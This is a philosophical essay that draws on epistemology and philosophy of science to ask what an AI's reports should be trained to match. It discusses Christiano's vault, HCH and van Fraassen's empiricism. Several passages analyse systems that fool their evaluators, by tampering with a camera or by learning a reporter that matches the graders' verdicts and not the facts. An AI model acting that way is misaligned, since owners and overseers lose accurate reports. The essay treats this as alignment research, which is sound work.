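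Christiano met a practical version of this problem when he considered how to train a machine to predict the person's answers. He first planned to have the person answer random strings of data as practice questions. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so if 100,000 coin flips happened to spell out a sensible question about scientific method, the person would rightly suspect something odd and might not answer as they normally would. He therefore changed the plan to use the kind of questions the machine would really have to answer.

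### A human consulting copies of the same process

*Humans consulting HCH*, also by Christiano, presents a simpler version. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the machine. In effect he can consult copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies. The name HCH is short for the title:

HCH(q) = the answer Hugh gives to q when he can put other questions to HCH.

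In the comments on the 2018 posting of *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader points out that this process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. If so, "what HCH would say" doesn't determine a single verdict. Limiting the number of levels solves this problem, because the copies at the bottom answer without help and the answers at every level above follow from theirs. The limit also weakens the scheme, because a chain of reasoning can be no longer than the number of levels allows.

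Like Peirce's community of inquirers, HCH has a huge number of investigators working on every question under the same ideal conditions. But Peirce's investigators start with opposed views, use different methods and keep collecting new observations. The investigators in HCH are all copies of one man, Hugh, with the same education. Agreement between them is therefore much weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between astronomers with different instruments.

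A version of Plantinga's trick also works against HCH. The statement "Nobody has ever built HCH" is true, but every copy of Hugh has a working machine on his desk, so he has good reason to deny it. As with considered judgment, he can get the answer right if he knows that the question is about a world in which he is only imaginary. This problem doesn't affect most of the questions that developers want to ask, including whether the diamond is in the vault. For those questions, Hugh needs the right evidence. If every copy sees only footage from a tampered camera, HCH may be as wrong as the owners.

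### Knowing whatever the model knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether an evaluator could be better informed than the system it evaluates. The evaluator, A, might be HCH or a human judging a debate between two AI systems. The system, C, can be any computation, such as the prediction model in the vault.

C may not answer questions, so we first have to credit it with beliefs on the basis of what it does. If a chess program gives up a pawn to attack sooner, for example, we can suppose that it is trying to win and work out what it must believe the pawn is worth. Then A "dominates" C if, from our point of view, learning what C believes would never give us a reason to depart from what A says:

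𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)]

Here X is any quantity, 𝔼[X] is our estimate of it, 𝔼ᴬ and 𝔼ᶜ are the estimates of A and C, and Φ is anything simple that we might learn about those estimates. Suppose A gives a 70% chance that the diamond is still there, while the beliefs we ascribe to C give 10%. If A dominates C, our estimate should still be 70% after we learn both numbers. If learning C's estimate would move ours below 70%, we think C has noticed something that A missed.

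No fixed evaluator could dominate every possible computation, so Christiano lets the evaluator A become more powerful as the computation C does. The evaluation method is ascription universal if, for every C, some version of A dominates C, where that version is allowed to be somewhat more powerful than C. This resembles Putnam's later view that the conditions for judging a claim need only be good enough for the question at hand.

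Christiano's definition, however, depends on whether we would believe A or C, rather than on which is right. He considered requiring A to be more accurate than C about everything, but no evaluator could meet that requirement, because even learning a true fact makes some of a person's other estimates worse. If our trust in A is misplaced, A can dominate C and still be wrong about the diamond.

Christiano thinks this is good enough for its purpose. People worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad to happen. If we don't expect any system to fool the evaluator, one of those reasons is gone, though something bad may still happen. I think that is a sensible basis for deciding what to build, but it can't reassure anyone with different background beliefs. As Christiano says, a debate judged by Alice isn't universal from his perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything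 he knows.

The definition is also incomplete. Christiano doesn't say exactly which ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation are reasonable, and calls this the biggest source of informality in the proposal. *Nuances with ascription universality* discusses the same gap. The definition also has trouble when X depends on the evaluator, such as whether A will answer "no" to the question it is considering. Finding out A's estimate could then change the thing being estimated, much as walking into the hall changes whether it is empty. Christiano restricts Φ to properties that he hopes will avoid such paradoxes, but he isn't sure the restriction is right.

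### Mistakes that every copy shares

Suppose Hugh learned a false medical rule from a textbook. If he asks 10,000 copies of himself whether the rule is right, they may all confirm it. Consulting more copies removes mistakes that only some of them make, but not mistakes they all make. If people are systematically bad at weighing indirect evidence, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, every copy in HCH will have the same weakness.

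Christiano replies that the person can check their own work in enormous detail. One copy of Hugh can try to derive the medical rule from basic biology, another can look for patients who don't fit it, and another can list the ways in which textbooks go wrong. Christiano compares this to computing on unreliable hardware, where the important question is whether checking removes errors faster than it adds new ones.

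If an answer depends on 100 smaller answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. If checking catches nine out of ten errors and adds none, the chance rises to about 90%.

But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the checks can find them, and a shared blind spot violates both assumptions. The reply is therefore most convincing in fields like physics. *TheoPhysEval* reports that its specialists found mistakes in their own solutions when asked to recheck them. Replacing the copies of Hugh with people who disagree would bring HCH closer to what Peirce had in mind. It would help with mistakes that only some people make, but not with those that nearly everyone makes.

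### Reasoning that no team of humans can follow

Christiano challenges his own proposal with the example of a small child who, even with unlimited help from copies of herself, would have nothing useful to say about political economy. Adults might be similarly limited in some kinds of reasoning. He replies that adults, unlike a four-year-old, know to ask "How should I approach this question?" There may be a threshold beyond which a thinker can work anything out by taking enough small steps. He finds this plausible for mathematics and games, and is less sure about other domains.

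The hardest cases for an evaluator are computations that search through many programs, keep one that predicts past data well, and use it on new cases. The program's success on past data is a reason to believe its new predictions, even if nobody understands how it works. An evaluator that ignored that success would therefore fail to dominate the computation.

Christiano shows how a team might catch up with such a program. Suppose that it reasons from hidden premises, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The team can work out how well those premises predict the past data, and then apply Bayes' rule:

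P(premises | data) = P(data | premises) × P(premises) / P(data)

The premises become more probable if the data are much more likely when the premises are true than when they are false. The team can then follow the program's deductions for itself.

The task is harder if the program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom. The simulation may contain all the information about what Alice will say next, but only as the positions of atoms. The team would have to search for a hypothesis that connects those positions to Alice's words, and test it against other things they know about Alice. The owners of the vault would have to do something similar to connect the model's internal calculations to the diamond.

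These replies show that some opaque reasoning is within reach of human teams in principle, assuming the team can come up with the right premises or connecting hypotheses and has time to test them. Christiano doesn't think any of the practical versions he lists would be universal without additional mechanisms. Keeping the evaluator safe also conflicts with keeping it well informed. Showing people arbitrarily complicated material may confuse or manipulate them, so he would let each person see only small pieces. But people who see only small pieces can't apply knowledge that requires a larger picture.

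### A definition of truth or a stand-in for it

Christiano doesn't hold an epistemic theory of truth, at least for facts like the weight of Mars, although his proposal to treat a verdict under idealized conditions as "the right answer" can suggest one. His remark about Mars allows that his considered judgment of its weight could be inaccurate, which would be impossible if the weight simply were whatever he judged it to be. He treats that judgment as a stand-in for the truth, good enough to act on when a machine has to decide what to do, and says that he would happily settle for a very good answer.

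Defining truth as an ideal evaluator's verdict requires a different defense from using that verdict as a stand-in for truth. The definition has to hold for every statement, so a single counterexample, such as "ideal conditions will never obtain", refutes it. Someone using the verdict as a stand-in can avoid that question. But while the definition makes ideal verdicts true automatically, someone using a stand-in needs evidence that the ideal evaluator would be right about the questions they plan to ask, such as those about diamonds or drug trials. They can only get that evidence from questions whose answers they already know.

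Nobody can run HCH, so using it as a stand-in for truth requires a second stand-in for HCH itself. *Humans consulting HCH* notes that we can't give a model the scores HCH would assign as feedback, so ordinary methods can't train a model to maximize them. We could instead train a model to predict what a real person says with the model's help, or reward it for answers that such a person rates highly. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) addresses the more modest goal of predicting the judgments people reach after slow analysis, research and discussion. In each case, the trained model's answers can differ from the ideal evaluator's, which can themselves differ from the truth.

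The definition may still be right for some questions. If everyone who understood a joke would keep accepting the same answer about whether it is funny, however much more they learned, it's hard to see what could make that answer wrong. Some people think the same about "What should the machine do?", at least when the machine is supposed to serve one particular person. They think the right answer is whatever that person would judge after careful thought, if the process goes well. A moral realist will say that this judgment is only evidence of the right answer, just as a judgment about the weight of Mars is only evidence of what Mars weighs.

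## Reporting only what is observable or also its hidden causes

Even if some truths can't be checked, an AI may not need to report them. Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about theories. Atomic theory describes particles too small to see and predicts what people will see in a laboratory. Most scientists would like it to be right about both, but perhaps it succeeds as long as it is right about what people can see.

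### Two aims for science

Scientific realism is the view that science aims at theories that are literally true, including their claims about things nobody can observe, and that accepting a theory means believing it. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed constructive empiricism, the view that science has the more modest aim of producing empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things are all true. On this view, a theory can be completely successful even if it is wrong about unobservable things.

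The "aim" here is the standard of success for the activity, as checkmate is in chess, whatever the players personally want. According to van Fraassen, a physicist who believes in electrons believes more than science requires, but she isn't making a mistake.

His fuller definition treats a theory as a family of models, each describing a way the world could be if the theory were true. Part of each model represents observable things. The theory is empirically adequate if, in at least one model, that part matches all actual observable things and events, past, present or future, including those nobody records. The rest of the model need not match anything.

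Unlike Ayer, van Fraassen doesn't tie the meaning of a statement to how people could check it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that he reads theories literally, so "Atoms contain electrons" is either true or false and can't be reinterpreted as a remark about instrument readings. A constructive empiricist can therefore agree with a realist that there are facts about electrons that nobody could establish. They disagree about whether science has failed if it gets those facts wrong.

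Van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A physicist who accepts atomic theory in this sense uses it to design experiments and talks about electrons as freely as a realist does. A realist would say that Robert Millikan discovered something about electrons when he measured their charge with drops of oil. Van Fraassen says that Millikan found a regularity in how the drops behave and used it to fill in a number that the theory had left open.

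Something is observable if a person in front of it, under the right conditions, would observe it without instruments. The moons of Jupiter are observable because a traveler who got close enough would see them. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), van Fraassen argues that light is not observable. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box and shone a bright beam into it so that the light hit neither the walls nor anything inside. A person looking in sees only blackness until a lever moves an object into the beam, and then the object shines brightly. We see lit objects but not the light, and Aristotle explained what we see without supposing that light is a thing.

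### The argument from caution

Believing that a theory is empirically adequate is risky, since nobody will ever check everything it implies about observable things. Believing that it is true is riskier still. A realist may reply that someone who has gone so far beyond the evidence might as well believe the theory is true. Van Fraassen disagreed, writing that it is no principle of good reasoning that "one might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb", a saying from the days when English courts hanged people for stealing either animal.

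This argument doesn't show that believing in electrons is irrational, and van Fraassen doesn't say it is. He gives the example of the French mathematician Siméon Poisson, who was convinced that light consists of particles. Poisson devised an experiment to refute the wave theory of light, but the result supported that theory. Van Fraassen thinks Poisson had been reasonable to believe in the particles, but could also reasonably have suspended judgment.

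Realists often argue that we should believe a theory because it explains the evidence simply and well. Van Fraassen regards simplicity and explanatory power as reasons to use a theory rather than signs that it is true. For example, Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides well, although physicists no longer think it is true.

A psychological experiment by Tania Lombrozo gives him some support. Participants chose between explaining a patient's symptoms by one disease or by a combination of two. Most preferred the single disease until they were told that the combination was ten times as likely. This shows that people can like simple explanations too much, but not that simplicity is never evidence, since one disease usually is more probable than two.

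The best-known objection comes from Hilary Putnam, who argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't true. Van Fraassen replied that scientists select theories much as nature selects organisms. They discard theories that make false predictions, so it is no surprise that the remaining ones predict well. But this explains only why the surviving theories fit the data they have already been tested against, not why they go on to predict new things correctly, which is what impresses realists.

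Researchers can test whether good predictions require the right hidden causes by training a model on a simulated world whose causes they know. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that summarized its answers. In Newton's law, the force depends on both masses and the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance.

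A model can predict unseen orbits extremely well without having learned the law that produces them. This supports van Fraassen's position, although the same simulation generated both the training and test solar systems. Putnam's argument is more persuasive for theories that succeed in areas far from the data scientists used to develop them.

### Why not stop at what people have observed?

The philosopher Gideon Rosen showed a problem with aiming only to fit what people have actually observed. If caution is a good reason to prefer empirical adequacy to truth, it seems to be an even better reason to adopt this narrower aim. Rosen imagined an archaeologist whose theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far. She can either dig the last patch of ground, which might contain an urn that refutes her theory, or destroy it. If science aimed only to fit what people observe, she could guarantee success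 by destroying the site.

Under constructive empiricism, she gains nothing by destroying the site, because the buried urns are observable and her theory has to be right about them whether or not anyone digs them up. Rosen concluded that empirical adequacy may be the most cautious aim that still explains why scientists do experiments.

The archaeologist's temptation closely resembles the vault problem, in which a system that only has to fit its camera's footage can succeed by tampering with the camera.

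### Three targets for an AI's reports

A developer could ask an AI's reports to match any of the following:

1. The record, meaning the sensor data that the system actually stored.
2. Everything that people could observe if they were well placed, whether or not anybody is.
3. The hidden causes as well, meaning the unobservable things that produce what people observe.

Suppose a thief has taken the diamond but the camera still shows it. The report "the diamond is on the pedestal" matches the camera's record but fails the second target, because anyone who walked into the vault would see an empty pedestal. The diamond's absence is observable even though nobody has observed it. So a developer can reject a report that matches only the camera's record without accepting scientific realism.

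Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap between the first two targets in the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves, which don't show the board, and then trained them further to reconstruct it. The models often put pieces in the wrong places, a mistake anyone watching an ordinary game could see. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one, so the models had still recovered enough of the board to continue the list.

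The second target already includes truths that nobody can verify. Socrates's sneeze was observable, so a theory that gets it wrong is not empirically adequate, even though no grader will ever find out. But graders can check many claims about things that van Fraassen calls unobservable.

| | Evaluators can check it | Evaluators cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | How many spoons are in the drawer | Whether Socrates sneezed |
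| Unobservable | Whether a water sample contains bacteria, if they trust the laboratory | Whether a particle has a definite position when nobody measures it |

Van Fraassen's distinction therefore does little to help developers decide which answers they can grade. It concerns what a report has to get right to count as a success.

### Microscopes

The bacteria are in the bottom row only because van Fraassen doesn't count looking through a microscope as observing. He thinks of microscopes as machines that produce new things to see rather than windows onto a smaller world. He compares their images to rainbows, which he calls "public hallucinations". Everyone can see a rainbow and a camera can photograph it, but there is no colored arch in the sky. When we see a tree reflected in a pond, we can also look at the tree and compare the two. With a microscope, we can only suppose that the image resembles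 a real object.

In a strong reply, Ian Hacking described a machine that draws a grid and then makes smaller and smaller copies until they are too small to see. Under a microscope, the tiny grid has the same shape as the large one, even when viewed with microscopes that work on quite different physical principles. Hacking thought it absurd to call this a coincidence. Van Fraassen answered that saying "we made the grid that way" assumes what is in dispute, and that agreement between instruments need not have a true explanation.

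An evaluator would have little reason to adopt that position, though it is consistent. Anyone who doubts the tiny grid because no one can see it unaided would also have to doubt most medical tests. Dellsén (2024), in *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, adds that a strict ban on instruments seems to imply that people who wear glasses see only images on their lenses.

Van Fraassen says he wouldn't much mind if his readers counted optical microscopes as a means of observation, as long as they drew a line somewhere between the observable and the unobservable. Counting them would put the bacteria in the top row of the table but leave the particle where it is.

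### When a report needs the hidden causes

Most everyday reports are correct under both the second and third targets or under neither, because a mistake about a hidden cause usually leads to a mistake about something observable. If an AI wrongly reports that a town's water contains no bacteria, people who drink it may fall ill, and the report would then fit badly with what anyone could see in the town.

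The two targets come apart when the mistake never has visible effects. Suppose that the thief replaces the diamond with a fake that looks and feels exactly the same, and that nobody ever tests it. "There is a stone on the pedestal" is true. "The stone is made of carbon" is false, but no observable event will ever conflict with it. Van Fraassen discusses a similar case in a note, asking whether a theory has to be right about which clouds carry an electric charge. The answer, he says, depends on whether "charged" implies that there are unobservable things. "Made of carbon" seems to imply that there are atoms, so the owners need the third target if they want to know what the stone is made of. (The second target still rules out the report "nobody swapped the stone", since a person in the vault could have watched the thief do it.)

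Plans that nobody carries out are a more important case. The vault's system acts on only one of the many plans it considers. Empirical adequacy concerns only what actually happens, so a theory could be wrong about every rejected plan and still be empirically adequate. But the owners can't choose well without knowing what those plans would have done. Van Fraassen thinks the truth of such "what if" statements depends on what the speaker holds fixed. "If Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion" is true if we hold fixed that the fuse leads to gunpowder, but false if we also hold fixed that Tom is careful and would disconnect the fuse first. The owners can say what to hold fixed, however, and they would still want the answer to be right.

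A model's own workings provide another example. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to split a model's internal activity into separate features, which they then label, for example, as "French text". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how a constructive empiricist can use these features to predict and control what the model does without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) likewise proposes judging explanations of opaque models by empirical adequacy rather than literal truth.

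Reporting only what is observable is often enough. If a feature labeled "deception" becomes active whenever a model lies, people can use it to detect lies without settling what it represents. Such a report is less satisfactory if they want to know why the model lied, because two accounts of the mechanism may both fit everything the model ever does and still imply different reasons for the lie.

Training for accurate predictions may even favor a model that represents hidden causes less accurately. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated orbits, varied how many past positions each could use, and tested how well physical quantities could be read from the models' internal activity. They could recover the gravitational force almost perfectly from a model that used only the last two positions (R² of about 0.999), but less accurately from one that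 used 100 (R² of about 0.9). From the 100-position model, they could recover the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly.

The first model seems to have calculated forces, as Newton did, and the second to have fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. The second model, which had the longer history, also made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy alone would choose the second, even though it represents force less precisely.

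That model wasn't wrong about anything, since the orbits were ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that works with forces would make better predictions in situations unlike its training data. If they are right, even a constructive empiricist has a practical reason to look for hidden causes, because finding them would help the model predict observable things.

*Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (Hooker and Hooker, 2017) suggests that machine learning might lead to the triumph of anti-realism, because it produces "naked predictions", numbers with no interpretation attached. This describes the orbit model fairly well. It fits a language model less well, because the output can be a claim about something unobservable, such as "the water contains bacteria". Under van Fraassen's literal reading, that claim is true or false.

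### An AI among the observers

What counts as observable depends on who is observing. Paul Churchland imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope in place of the left eye, who would say they can see viruses. Van Fraassen replied that we have to decide whether they belong to our community of observers. If they do, viruses are observable; otherwise, each humanoid is to us like a human with an instrument attached, and viruses remain unobservable.

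The same question arises about an AI with its own sensors. Suppose an AI inspects a warehouse with a gamma-ray detector and falsely reports that there is no radiation. If the AI counts as one of the observers, the radiation is observable and the report fails the second target. If the AI counts as an instrument, the report fails only if it conflicts with something people could notice, such as burns or the clicking of a Geiger counter.

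Dellsén argues that this dependence has an absurd consequence. Better observers could join the community ("epistemic immigration"), or existing members could improve their senses ("epistemic upgrading"). Either change would increase the number of things a theory has to get right, so a successful theory could suddenly become a failure. Scientists who wanted their theories to stay successful would then have a reason to keep better observers out, but real scientists don't seem to worry about this.

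Van Fraassen replied in 2024 that science can have other aims, such as theories that cover more of the world. Mohler and Monton (2025), in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*, add that he would never count truth about the unobservable among these aims. Van Fraassen also argued that newcomers threaten a theory only if their reports contradict it and existing members can't reproduce those reports with any instrument. In that case, the existing members may refuse to count the reports as observations.

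In *Expanding the Empirical Realm: No Threat to Constructive Empiricism*, Gava (2024) replies instead that nobody is in a position to know that a theory is empirically adequate. If so, scientists never know that they have a success to protect.

Van Fraassen's second reply is reasonable for a scientific community but offers little help with an AI. People most need the AI's reports when they can't reproduce them, which is also when false reports are hardest to catch. Treating the AI as a fellow observer wouldn't make those reports more reliable. Developers would do better to ask for the truth about the radiation, which doesn't depend on who belongs to the community, and to treat the AI as an instrument whose accuracy they still have to test.

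### What people care about

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values concern things people can't directly sense. He imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by asking them to rank possible worlds based on pictures of each. In some of the worlds, there is a genocide in a country that the news rarely covers. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include a report of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

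Wentworth models the person as someone who chooses actions to maximize

𝔼[u(X)]

Here X stands for all the variables in the person's picture of the world, u measures how good each possible state of those variables is, and 𝔼 is the average over the states, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are. Most of the variables are latent. The person calculates only an estimate of u(X), but cares about u(X) itself. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. An AI that raised the estimate by sending forged letters from the friend would not give them what they wanted.

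This is a good argument against making the record the target, but a weaker one for including unobservable causes, because Wentworth's latent variables differ from van Fraassen's unobservables. Wentworth counts trees and cars as latent, since people infer them from the light that reaches their eyes, whereas van Fraassen would say that people see them. Mass graves are also observable in van Fraassen's sense, and so is much of the missing friend's life.

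Some people care about more than what is observable. Wentworth says that he cares whether a smiling face belongs to a happy person or is only a fixed grin. A happy person can at least tell us how they feel, but a fish's pain may never show clearly in what it does. An AI could describe every movement of the fish correctly and still be wrong about the pain. It would meet the target of reporting only what is observable, but it would give a wrong answer to someone who wants to know whether the fish feels pain.

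The main problem Wentworth raises is that some latent variables may correspond to nothing in the world. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person. An AI that uses the person's picture of the world may predict poorly, but a better picture may not include the things the person cares about. This case is easier for reports than for values, because an AI can answer that there are no ghosts.

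A true report about hidden causes may be useless to the person who asked for it. Wentworth notes that a premodern thinker might have had no concept of genetic engineering. If an AI told a medieval farmer which gene it had changed in his wheat, the report would be correct, but he wouldn't understand it. He would learn more from hearing that the wheat will survive the next outbreak of rust, which he could check for himself.

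## Truth, the model's belief or the evaluator's verdict as the target

People may want an AI to tell them about things they can't check, but that doesn't make the truth about those things a sensible training target. A skeptic could say that it is pointless to aim for something that no grade can reflect. The case for aiming at it anyway has four steps:

1. The question has a correct answer.
2. Grading doesn't determine what the question means, so it doesn't determine which answer is correct.
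3. The model may have evidence about the answer that its evaluator lacks.
4. Developers can want answers to match something that they can't use to compute the score.

Conclusion: developers can sensibly aim for the correct answer to a question that no evaluator can check.

"Sensibly" means that the answers have something to match, and that a model could match it other than by luck. Whether training gets a model to do so is a separate question.

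### What the steps assume

The argument needs bivalence only for the question at hand. Even Dummett could accept that the diamond is either on the pedestal or not, because somebody could look. A strict anti-realist will reject the first step in the case of Socrates's sneeze, and a supervaluationist will reject it in the case of Tom's baldness.

Putnam raised a different doubt, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a bag of three coins. Ernie says it contains three objects. Maxi counts every combination of coins as a further object and says it contains seven. Putnam thought a count is correct only relative to some way of dividing up the world. A realist can reply that Ernie and Maxi mean different things by "object". A developer can avoid the dispute by asking how many coins are in the bag.

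Someone who thinks a word's meaning is nothing more than its use might reject the second step. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that meaning contains nothing beyond what we can gather from people's observable behavior. But the relevant behavior is that of everyone who uses the word "diamond", including jewelers, insurers and thieves, and the vault's graders are only a few of those people. If the graders mark "yes" as correct when the diamond is gone, they have made a mistake in a language they share with everyone else.

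Putnam himself gave an argument for this step. He imagined a planet just like ours, except that the liquid its people call "water" has a different chemical composition. He argued that their word refers to that liquid and ours refers to H2O, even if nobody can tell the two apart. On this view, called semantic externalism, every grader could call a sample "water" and be wrong. David Lewis rejected externalism, but grading doesn't change a sentence's content on his view either, because he identified that content with the possible situations in which the sentence is true.

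The third step holds for the vault if, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the prediction model represents the tampering. But it fails for Socrates's sneeze, about which a model has no evidence, so developers should train the model to say that nobody can tell.

A thermometer shows why the fourth step is plausible. Its maker can adjust it in ice water and boiling water, whose temperatures are known, but wants it to read correctly in a patient's mouth. This works because the liquid inside expands fairly evenly between the two points. A model's answers may not carry over so regularly from easy questions to hard ones. That is a reason to doubt that the method will work, but it doesn't show that the aim makes no sense. People who define "target" as whatever quantity training maximizes will reject the fourth step, but they then need another word for what the developers were hoping to achieve.

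### One theft, four answers

Suppose that the vault's owners ask, "Where is the diamond?" The facts are these:

- A thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy, panics, and drops the diamond down a ventilation shaft on the way out. No sensor covers the shaft.
- The camera shows a stone on the pedestal throughout, apart from a few missing frames.
- Under the pedestal is an emergency safe, designed to take in the diamond and put up a glass decoy. The stored log shows that it opened and closed during the missing frames. In fact it malfunctioned and took in nothing.
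- Pressure sensors in the floor registered someone walking from the pedestal to the exit. The model used these readings, but the system didn't store them.

| Target | Answer | Reason for the answer | What the owners would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | In the ventilation shaft | The thief dropped it there | Search the shaft |
| What the model believes | With the thief | The floor sensors registered someone leaving | Call the police |
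| What the evaluator would say | On the pedestal | The camera shows a stone there | Nothing |
| What an idealized evaluator would say | In the emergency safe | Unlimited study of the stored recordings reveals that the stone is glass and that the safe opened | Open the safe |

The last answer depends on how we idealize the evaluator. An evaluator given the floor readings might agree with the model, and one allowed to search the building would find the diamond.

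A model that answers "with the thief" is honest, because it says what it believes, but it isn't truthful. If it said "in the ventilation shaft" without believing it, it would be truthful by accident but dishonest. The real evaluator would mark both answers wrong. The honest answer would help the owners more than "on the pedestal", because they would at least learn that something had happened.

All four answers would be the same in the vault's easy cases, such as when a thief carries off the diamond in full view of the camera.

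### The case for asking only what the model believes

Someone could accept all four steps and still think that the target for the vault's reporter should be the model's belief instead of the truth. One reason is that nobody has given a satisfactory formal definition of truth in general. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can't even define truth for its own sentences.

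But the owners don't need a general definition of truth. They want the reporter to answer "in the shaft" if and only if the diamond is in the shaft, and they can state this condition without using the word "true". They can state a similar condition for any other question they know how to ask. Defining what a machine believes is at least as hard as defining truth, as Christiano found when he tried to ascribe beliefs to computations.

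The logician next complains that finding out the truth means doing science. The owners wanted someone to translate what the prediction model had already worked out, and now they need a research program to check whether the model was right, as well as someone to check the program's findings.

This is correct about the reporter's job. No translation of the model's belief could reveal that the diamond is in the shaft, because the model doesn't believe it is there, so someone has to search for it. But aiming for true answers doesn't require one component to do everything. The prediction model can learn from how its predictions turn out, while the reporter learns to translate.

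Suppose that the prediction model's beliefs are right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, that the reporter conveys them correctly 90% of the time, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The reporter's answer is true when both components are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

A perfect reporter would raise this to 95%. A perfect prediction model with the existing reporter would raise it only to 90%. Faithful translation is therefore the more urgent problem in this example, but we learn this by judging the reports against the truth.

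The best argument for aiming at belief is that people sometimes need to know what an AI believes, even when it is wrong, to find out what it is trying to do. Suppose the vault's system mistakes a guard for a thief and is about to lock him in. A reporter that gave only the truth ("that man is a guard") would not reveal the mistake the system was about to act on.

For other purposes, belief is too weak a target, because a model with wildly false beliefs could meet it perfectly. In a language model, the same network also forms the beliefs and reports them, so training on the evaluator's verdicts might change what the model believes, and it could then honestly say "on the pedestal".

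A faithful report can also leave out what matters. Until 1863, nobody knew that "jade" covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose the vault's owners have a piece of jadeite in 1763, and one of the system's plans would turn it into nephrite. If they ask whether the jade will still be there, "yes" is both true and what the model believes, but they may be losing the mineral they would have cared about. Whether the target is truth or the model's belief, the reporter should also say that its answer omits a change the owners have no words for. It could look for such cases by testing whether its answer changes when the owners' words are made more precise in different ways.

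### Making the evaluator right by changing the dictionary

A reporter that translates the prediction model's beliefs needs a dictionary between the owners' words and the model's internal activity. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the model tracks what is at every point in space, while the owners think in terms such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". With the intended dictionary, the reporter finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of the owners' descriptions fits it.

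The logician also worries that training may find a different dictionary. Suppose that the prediction model separately tracks whether the diamond is in the vault and whether the camera shows a diamond. In 97 of 100 training cases, these agree. In the other three, the diamond is gone but the camera still shows one, so the owners mark "yes" as correct. A reporter whose dictionary pairs "the diamond is in the vault" with the diamond's presence matches the owners' grades in 97 cases, while one whose dictionary pairs those words with the camera image matches all 100. Training would favor the second dictionary, under which all the owners' verdicts are true.

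Speakers of either human language can object to a bad translation between the two, but the prediction model can't object to a bad translation by the reporter. In principle, a reporter could predict what the owners would say and then construct a dictionary that makes those statements true. Preferring simple dictionaries would rule out some of these, but pairing the words with the camera image may be just as simple as pairing them with the diamond.

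This is a serious problem for training, but it isn't a reason to target belief instead of truth. A reporter with the wrong dictionary reports that the diamond is there when the model represents it as gone, so it misreports the model's beliefs too. We can call the dictionary wrong only because the owners' word "diamond" already means something other than a picture of one.

### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

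Putnam argued that nothing determines which dictionary is right, even for our own words. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* traces his argument to *Meaning and the Moral Sciences* (1978). If the argument works, it undermines the second step of the case for truth, because the owners' question would have no fixed meaning for the graders to get wrong.

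The argument uses the logician's notion of an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each general word, such as "cat". In outline, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* runs:

1. Suppose that T is an ideal theory, which passes every test we can think of. T is consistent, we can write it in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), and it correctly says that the world contains infinitely many things.
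2. Gödel proved in 1930 that any consistent theory of this kind has an interpretation that makes all its sentences true. The objects in it might be numbers.
3. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, T also has such an interpretation with exactly as many objects as the world contains.
4. Pair each of those objects with a thing in the world, and transfer the words accordingly. All of T's sentences are now true of things in the world.

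Conclusion: T is true under an interpretation that passes every test, so an ideal theory can't be false.

Realists think an ideal theory could be false. They will say that an interpretation that makes it true isn't the one we intended, but Putnam asks what could make any other interpretation the intended one. He also showed how to reinterpret "cat" to refer to cherries in the actual world, and "mat" to refer to trees, without changing whether "a cat is on a mat" is true in any possible situation.

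The natural reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, rather than cherries, cause us to use it. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory", because we can add the sentence "words refer to what causes their use" to T and then reinterpret "refer" and "causes" so that it comes out true as well.

Lewis and Michael Devitt objected that making a description of a condition come out true is different from meeting the condition. If causes fix what words refer to, they do so whether or not anyone can reinterpret the sentence that states this. Michael Resnick added that Putnam's answer works only if T can express every condition we might place on its interpretations. By Tarski's theorem, T can't express the condition that all its own sentences are true.

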